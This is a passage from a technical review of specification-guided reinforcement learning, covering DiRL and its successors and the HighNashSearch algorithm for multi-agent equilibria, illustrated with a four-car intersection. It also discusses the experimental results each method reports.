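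The theorem doesn't guarantee that the plan is optimal. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path when edge weights are fixed, but here an edge's weight depends on how the robot entered the region where the edge begins. Suppose two routes lead to the same doorway. The first succeeds 95% of the time but leaves the robot facing the wrong way, so the next step works only half the time. The second succeeds 90% of the time and leaves the robot facing forward, so the next step works 95% of the time.

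DiRL keeps the first route because it is the more reliable way to the doorway, but its overall success probability is only 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, compared with 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 for the second. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the search order as a heuristic. The theorem also does not guarantee that reinforcement learning will find a good policy for any particular edge.

### The experiments

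The main test uses a 16-room maze and five specifications of increasing length. The first is a choice between two rooms. The second is a full "segment", in which the robot must reach the diagonally opposite corner of a rectangle of rooms through at least one of the other two corners. The remaining three chain two, three and four segments. The robot must avoid obstacles throughout.

DiRL learned good policies for all five specifications, in results averaged over 10 runs. None of the baselines learned any beyond the second. The baselines included SPECTRL, the TLTL reward, two reward-machine algorithms and abstract value iteration. DiRL also learned all five in a version of the maze with many doors blocked.

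The number of training steps DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. This saves a lot of training, because each extra segment adds four edges but doubles the number of routes. A chain of ten segments would have 40 edges and 1,024 routes, and DiRL would train each edge at most once.

These results are strong evidence that splitting a long task helps, but the setting suits DiRL. Movement in the maze has no noise, so the test does not show how well the method works when movement is random. DiRL could also restart the simulator partway through a task, whereas SPECTRL learns from whole rollouts.

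The DiRL paper labels its abstract value iteration baseline "R-AVI", but the description fits A-AVI. Jothimurugan and colleagues write that the baseline trained all edge policies several times with different starting distributions, as A-AVI does. The earlier paper on abstract value iteration ran R-AVI only to plan a new route with existing options after an obstacle had appeared in the maze. So DiRL most likely beat A-AVI, the practical version of the method. The measure also favored the baseline, because its curves count every rollout that reaches the final region, even if it violates the specification on the way.

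The other main test uses a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a block and move it to a target. Its specification is a sequence of four subgoals: gripper near the block, block in the gripper, block above the table, and block at the target. One variant fixes the target, and another offers a choice between two pairs of targets. In results averaged over 5 runs, DiRL learned all three tasks, while the baselines were ineffective.

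Much of the help here comes from the user, who chooses the subgoals. For example, the predicate for "near the block" requires the gripper to be wide open, aligned with the block and slightly above it. A user who can write that predicate already knows how to approach a grasp. DiRL cannot discover such a subgoal if the formula leaves it out.

### Starting in the middle of a task

DiRL assumes that training can restart from any state the robot has already visited. This is easy in most simulators but not with a physical robot. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest a workaround, which is to start from the beginning each time, run the policies already learned until the robot reaches the right region, and train from there. In the nine-room example, the robot would repeat S0→S1 before every attempt at S1→S3. Longer tasks need more of these extra steps, since each attempt includes all the earlier subtasks.

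*Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach in LSTS, which also changes how the learner divides its training among edges. DiRL spends a preset amount of training on every edge it tries, even one that it cannot learn. LSTS trains in short bursts, updating a running average of the edge's return after each one, and usually picks the edge with the highest average next. Once a policy for an edge is reliable enough, LSTS drops every other edge that could only lead to the same place.

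In a grid world where the agent must fetch one of two keys, open a door and reach a goal without touching lava, the averages over 10 trials were:

| Method | Interactions with the environment | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTS | 2.72 million | 96% |
| LSTS, continuing to the next subtask without a reset | 2.45 million | 95% |
| DiRL, stopping each edge once it has converged | 4.06 million | 95% |
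| DiRL | 5.47 million | 94% |

LSTS improves on DiRL by a factor of two, though Shukla and colleagues write of savings of "orders of magnitude". About half of the saving over DiRL comes from stopping training when a policy has converged, which DiRL could also do. LSTS can also end up with a worse route, because it discards the alternatives as soon as one route to a vertex works. Shukla and colleagues suggest training the alternatives less often instead of dropping them.

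### Taking later subtasks into account

DiRL is also limited because it commits to one fixed path. The best next subtask may depend on where in a region the robot has arrived, and the best way to carry out one subtask may depend on which subtask follows.

*Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (Xu and Fekri, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must visit a red ball and then a blue ball behind a locked door. The key is in the room where the robot starts. A policy trained only to reach the red ball leaves the key behind, so the robot has to come back for it.

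Their method trains a planner that takes as input the robot's current state and the graph of the remaining task. The planner predicts how the state will change after each possible subtask, and a graph neural network passes information about later subtasks back to the current point in the task. The planner uses this to choose the next subtask and estimate the remaining reward. The policy that moves the robot also receives a summary of the remaining subtasks, so it can learn to pick up the key on the way.

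In three simulated environments, this method generally earned more reward than a version of the logical options framework, which trains each subtask separately. Separate training did best only in a simple environment with few dependencies between subtasks. Xu and Fekri did not compare their method with DiRL. Their method has no chain of separately measured edge policies, so a bound like Theorem 4.2 does not carry over to it.

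### Verified policies

DiRL's success probabilities are estimates, which may not be enough where a failure is dangerous. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) replaces these estimates with proofs. Its algorithm, CLAPS, uses the same abstract graphs but learns a certificate along with each edge policy.

The certificate is a function that works like a danger score. It is never negative, is at most 1 in every starting state and is at least λ in every unsafe state. Until the robot reaches the target, the score must fall on average at each step. Such a score rarely climbs from 1 to λ, so the robot reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. Žikelić and colleagues tighten this bound by using the minimum number of steps the robot needs to reach an unsafe state. For typical values in their nine-room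 environment and λ = 100, this raises the guarantee from 99% to 99.87%.

CLAPS multiplies the guarantees along a path, as DiRL multiplies its estimates. Each certificate covers every state in its starting region, so it doesn't matter how the robot entered, and the doorway problem does not arise. Unlike DiRL, CLAPS needs a mathematical model of the environment's dynamics, including the noise.

In a noisy version of the nine-room task, the software could not verify any single policy for the whole route. After splitting the task, it found a route of three verified subtasks, but the guarantees were weak, at 75.1% for a move to a neighbouring room and 57.7% for a move two rooms along. Three steps at 75% each would guarantee only 42% overall. The plotted rollouts never touched a wall, so the policies are probably much safer than could be proved.

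### Specifications the learner has not seen

DiRL plans and trains for one formula at a time. More recent methods train a single policy and then apply it to new formulas without further training. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compares five such methods on 19 environment variants, covering navigation and a robot arm. The table shows success rates in a navigation task with coloured zones, averaged over 5 seeds with 100 rollouts each.

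| Method | What the policy receives | Formulas like those in training | New kinds of formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | The whole remaining formula | 58% | 4% |
| GCRL-LTL | Subgoals chosen by a graph search | 85% | 63% |
| RAD-embeddings | A summary of the task's automaton | 92% | 69% |
| DeepLTL | A summary of the subgoal sequence | 84% | 71% |
| GenZ-LTL | Only the current subgoal | 98% | 96% |

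GenZ-LTL, an earlier method from the same research group, works through one subgoal at a time, much as DiRL does. Its lead in the comparison supports splitting up tasks, but it also treats safety constraints as hard limits, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. Looking ahead, as Xu and Fekri's approach does, could still help, even though GenZ-LTL succeeds without it. In a grid world where the researchers could compute the shortest routes, every method took more steps than necessary, and looking ahead should shorten routes.

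Guo and colleagues did not test SPECTRL or DiRL, so the benchmark does not show how a policy trained for one formula would compare with these general policies.

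## Training several agents with separate specifications

When several agents share an environment, each one's chance of success depends on what the others do. In *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022) study agents that each have their own SPECTRL formula, including cases where the formulas conflict. Their algorithm, HighNashSearch, looks for a set of policies that works well for the agents on average and in which no agent would gain much by changing its policy alone.

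Their running example is an intersection with four cars. The black car drives south. The blue, green and orange cars drive west, with blue in front. At each step, a car either moves forward or stays where it is. No car may crash, and each has a goal of its own:

- Black must cross before green and orange.
- Blue must cross before black and stay a car length ahead of green and orange.
- Green must cross before black.
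- Orange must cross before black.

Black and green cannot both succeed, so at most three cars can.

### Equilibrium and social welfare

The environment is now a Markov game, which extends an MDP to several agents. All agents act at the same time, and the probability of each next state depends on the combination of their actions, called the joint action. The game has finitely many states and actions and a fixed horizon H. As before, the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities.

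A joint policy π consists of one policy for each of the n agents. The score of agent i, written J_i(π), is the satisfaction probability of that agent's specification. Social welfare is the average score:

```
welfare(π) = [J_1(π) + ... + J_n(π)] / n
```

A joint policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its score by more than ε by changing only its own policy. The problem is to find the ε-Nash equilibrium with the highest welfare.

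At the intersection, the equilibrium condition rules out the plan with the highest welfare. If the black car waits until the others have crossed, three cars succeed and welfare is 0.75. But the blue car has to stay a car length ahead of green and orange, which leaves a gap behind it that the black car can slip into to reach its own goal. HighNashSearch therefore rejects this plan and eventually returns one in which the blue and black cars succeed, with a welfare of 0.5.

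### Proposing joint policies

Trying every joint policy is infeasible because the number of deterministic ones grows at least as fast as |A|^(|S|^(H−1)), where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of joint actions and H the horizon. With four cars (16 joint actions), 10 states and a horizon of 3, this is about 10^120. HighNashSearch therefore searches only joint policies that follow the structure of the formulas, much as DiRL does for one agent.

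For every subset of the agents, it combines their abstract graphs into a product abstract graph. Each vertex represents how far every agent in the subset has got in its own graph. Each edge moves at least one of these agents forward while the others stay where they are. A path is complete when every agent in the subset has reached a final vertex, and any rollout that achieves a complete path satisfies all of these agents' formulas.

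In the subset of the black and blue cars, each car's graph has a single edge, from the start to "crossed in time". The product of the two graphs has four vertices, five edges and three complete paths: black first, blue first, or both cars within one subtask. The black-first path can't succeed, because blue has to cross before black. The graph doesn't show this, so the algorithm has to learn it through training.

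Because the search covers every subset of agents, it can find plans that leave some agents' specifications unsatisfied. A product of all four cars' graphs would be useless here, since no plan satisfies all four formulas.

HighNashSearch trains a policy for each edge with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. It treats the group as a single agent that controls every car, so at this stage the black car waits if that helps the others. Each edge's policy starts from a mixture of the states in which the policies for the incoming edges end.

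The algorithm then chains the edge policies into path policies, simulates each one and ranks them by estimated welfare. Unlike DiRL, it keeps every path, so it doesn't discard one that would have been better overall. However, the number of paths can grow exponentially.

### Checking for profitable deviations

Policies trained to cooperate are usually not equilibria. HighNashSearch takes them in order of welfare and tries to turn each one into an equilibrium by adding punishment strategies. Each agent follows its cooperative policy as long as the others do. If one agent deviates, the others switch to strategies that minimise its score. Adding the punishments doesn't change the scores when everyone cooperates.

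Agents therefore need to see which actions the other agents chose, as well as where those agents ended up. In the experiments, a car that chooses to move has a 5% chance of staying in place, and this random failure to move does not count as a deviation.

The algorithm sets up a two-player zero-sum game to find out how much an agent could gain by deviating from the plan. The deviating agent maximises its probability of satisfying its own specification, and the other agents, acting as one player, minimise that probability. The game's state also includes the current position in the plan, the deviator's progress on its formula (tracked by a reward machine) and whether it has deviated yet. Until it deviates, the other agents keep to the plan.

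Solving these games requires a model of the environment. Starting from the initial state, the algorithm tries every joint action K times in every state it discovers and estimates the transition probabilities from the outcomes. The same model serves for all candidates and all agents. A candidate passes if the following holds for every agent:

```
estimated best deviation score ≤ current score + ε − δ
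```

Here δ is the largest error the estimate should have. Jothimurugan and colleagues used ε = 0.06 and δ = 0.01, so the limit is the current score plus 0.05. The following table uses made-up scores to apply the test to the two intersection plans.

| Plan | Car | Current score | Best deviation score | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black waits | Black | 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Fails |
| Blue, then black | Blue | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.03 | Passes |
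| Blue, then black | Black | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.02 | Passes |
| Blue, then black | Green | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Passes |
| Blue, then black | Orange | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Passes |

One failure is enough to reject the plan in which black waits. Subtracting δ allows for errors in the model. If green's estimate were exactly 0.05, its true gain could be as high as 0.06, which is still within ε. However, the test can reject a valid plan whose true gain lies between 0.04 and 0.06.

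### The guarantee and its cost

The user also chooses a failure probability p. With probability at least 1 − p, any joint policy that HighNashSearch returns is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The policy isn't guaranteed to have the highest possible welfare, because a better equilibrium may not be among the candidates.

HighNashSearch can find no equilibrium even when one exists, because its candidate plans are deterministic and follow paths in the product graphs. Every finite game with a fixed horizon has an equilibrium if the agents can randomise, a classical result that Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli restate for agents with logical goals in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

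By Theorem 6 of the HighNashSearch paper, the number of samples needed to estimate the model is at most on the order of

```
|S|³ · |M|² · |Q|⁴ · |A| · H⁴ / δ² · log(|S|·|A| / p)
```

where |M| is the number of memory states in the largest candidate plan and |Q| is the number of states in the largest reward machine. Doubling the horizon multiplies this bound by 16, and halving δ multiplies it by 4. The size of the reward machine can itself grow exponentially with the length of the formula. The worst-case running time is exponential in both the number of agents and the size of their specifications, largely because of the number of paths. The method also requires a finite set of states and, like DiRL, a simulator that can restart from any state seen before.

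The experiments didn't use enough samples for the guarantee to apply. For a game with 100 states, 16 joint actions, a horizon of 10, two memory states and three reward-machine states, the algorithm's formula for K gives about 10^15 samples of every joint action in every state when δ = 0.01 and p = 0.05. Jothimurugan and colleagues set K to 1,000. They checked the results separately by using Q-learning to search for each agent's best deviation, which is useful evidence, but the search can miss a profitable deviation.

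### The experiments

The main test compares HighNashSearch with two baselines on five sets of specifications for the intersection, with 10 runs each and a limit of 24 hours per run. Nash value iteration (NVI) estimates the game the same way, then works backwards from the last step. At each step, it picks the equilibrium with the highest welfare for that step alone. MAQRM gives each agent a reward machine and lets it learn its own policy by Q-learning, with no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. The table shows average social welfare.

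| Task | Cars | HighNashSearch | NVI | MAQRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1: two cars compete with one | 3 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| φ2: like φ3, but blue need not keep its distance | 4 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| φ3: the example above | 4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| φ4: all cars can succeed | 3 | 0.90 | 0.98 (4 of 10 runs finished) | 0.23 |
| φ5: two cars compete with three | 5 | 0.58 | 0.05 (7 of 10 runs finished) | No run finished |

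The largest gain that the Q-learning search found for any agent averaged at most 0.01 for HighNashSearch and 0.02 for NVI, so both came close to equilibria. For MAQRM, the average was between 0.20 and 0.51. NVI did better than HighNashSearch on φ4 but finished fewer than half of its runs.

NVI's low scores show why finding just any equilibrium is not enough. In another test, three agents drove along a single lane and had to reach the midpoint and the end in a particular order. HighNashSearch achieved a welfare of 1.00 and NVI 0.00, yet the search found no NVI agent that could do better by changing its policy alone. In the results of Jothimurugan and colleagues, NVI fell far behind on this task and two others, although they write that it achieves similar welfare when all agents can succeed.

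On φ2, HighNashSearch misses a better solution. Blue no longer has to keep its distance, so it can stop in the middle of the intersection until green and orange catch up. The black car then has no gap to slip into, and three cars succeed in an equilibrium. According to the paper, this plan is not among the candidates. This is probably because black waits during cooperative training, so blue gains nothing by blocking it.

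According to the paper, the algorithm therefore learns a solution in which only two cars succeed. But two successful cars out of four give a welfare of at most 0.5, so some runs must have done better to reach the reported average of 0.55 (standard deviation 0.10). Two runs with three successful cars and eight with two would give exactly these figures, so the search may sometimes find a blocking plan by chance.

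All of these environments are small, but the five-car task took 62 million simulation steps, and the longest task for two agents on a 4 × 4 grid took 87 million.

### Cooperating agents

If the agents share a single goal, equilibrium is not a concern, and the main difficulty is tracking every agent's progress. *DistSPECTRL* (Eappen and Jagannathan, 2022) extends SPECTRL to this case. Its language has local predicates, which concern one agent, such as "this robot has reached P", and global predicates, which concern all of them together, such as "all robots are at Q at the same time".

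A central task monitor would have to track every combination of local progress. For ten agents with five subtasks each, it could need 5^10, or almost ten million, states. DistSPECTRL gives each agent its own copy of the monitor, which reduces the total to about 50. Before a global subtask or a choice between subtasks, the agents wait for one another and decide the next step by majority vote. They still need access to the state of the whole system to evaluate global predicates.

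In a StarCraft II task with eight units, DistSPECTRL satisfied the specification in 87% of rollouts, while SPECTRL with a central controller never did. With six agents and a mixture of local and global subtasks, both failed. DistSPECTRL reached 94% only after Eappen and Jagannathan trained the agents in small groups and then merged the groups. With ten agents and only global subtasks, the central controller did slightly better than DistSPECTRL, at 99% against 97%. Separate monitors therefore help mainly when agents have subtasks of their own.

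### Other approaches to conflicting goals

Adalat and colleagues also give each agent its own logical goal in a game with unknown probabilities. They look for an equilibrium in which a chosen agent succeeds with at least a required probability, rather than one that maximises welfare. They prove that Nash-Q, a learning algorithm related to NVI, converges to an equilibrium under certain conditions. In practice, Nash-Q finished on only one of their eight games, a simple repeated matrix game, and timed out after 96 hours on the rest.

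For the other games, they used faster learners that have no such guarantee. They tested each result by holding the other agents' policies fixed and training one agent further to see whether it could improve. In seven of the eight games, the gains found for the selected joint policy totaled less than 0.05. In the remaining game, which involves harvesting apples from a commons, the total was 0.206. Adalat and colleagues note that this check can't certify an ε-Nash equilibrium, because the extra training may miss a better deviation.

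Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *SLICR*, object that methods based on Nash equilibria do not consider arbitrary or irrational opponents. An equilibrium limits what an agent can gain by deviating but does not protect the other agents' scores. If the green car broke the plan by mistake, the other cars would minimise green's score, and the guarantee would no longer cover their own chances of success.

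SLICR uses strategy logic, in which one can specify whose strategy may depend on whose. In one example, a ship must reach a harbour without meeting a pirate, and neither can see the other. No single route is safe against every pirate strategy, because the pirate can wait on any route, but the ship has a safe response to each fixed pirate strategy.

SLICR learns to respond to opponents by inferring their strategies from what its own agents observe. Rafieioskouei and colleagues report improvements of up to 90% over a method that models opponents without a specification, in tests including simulated football. SLICR aims to maximize the average probability of success over many opponent strategies, so it can score highly and still fail against a particular opponent.
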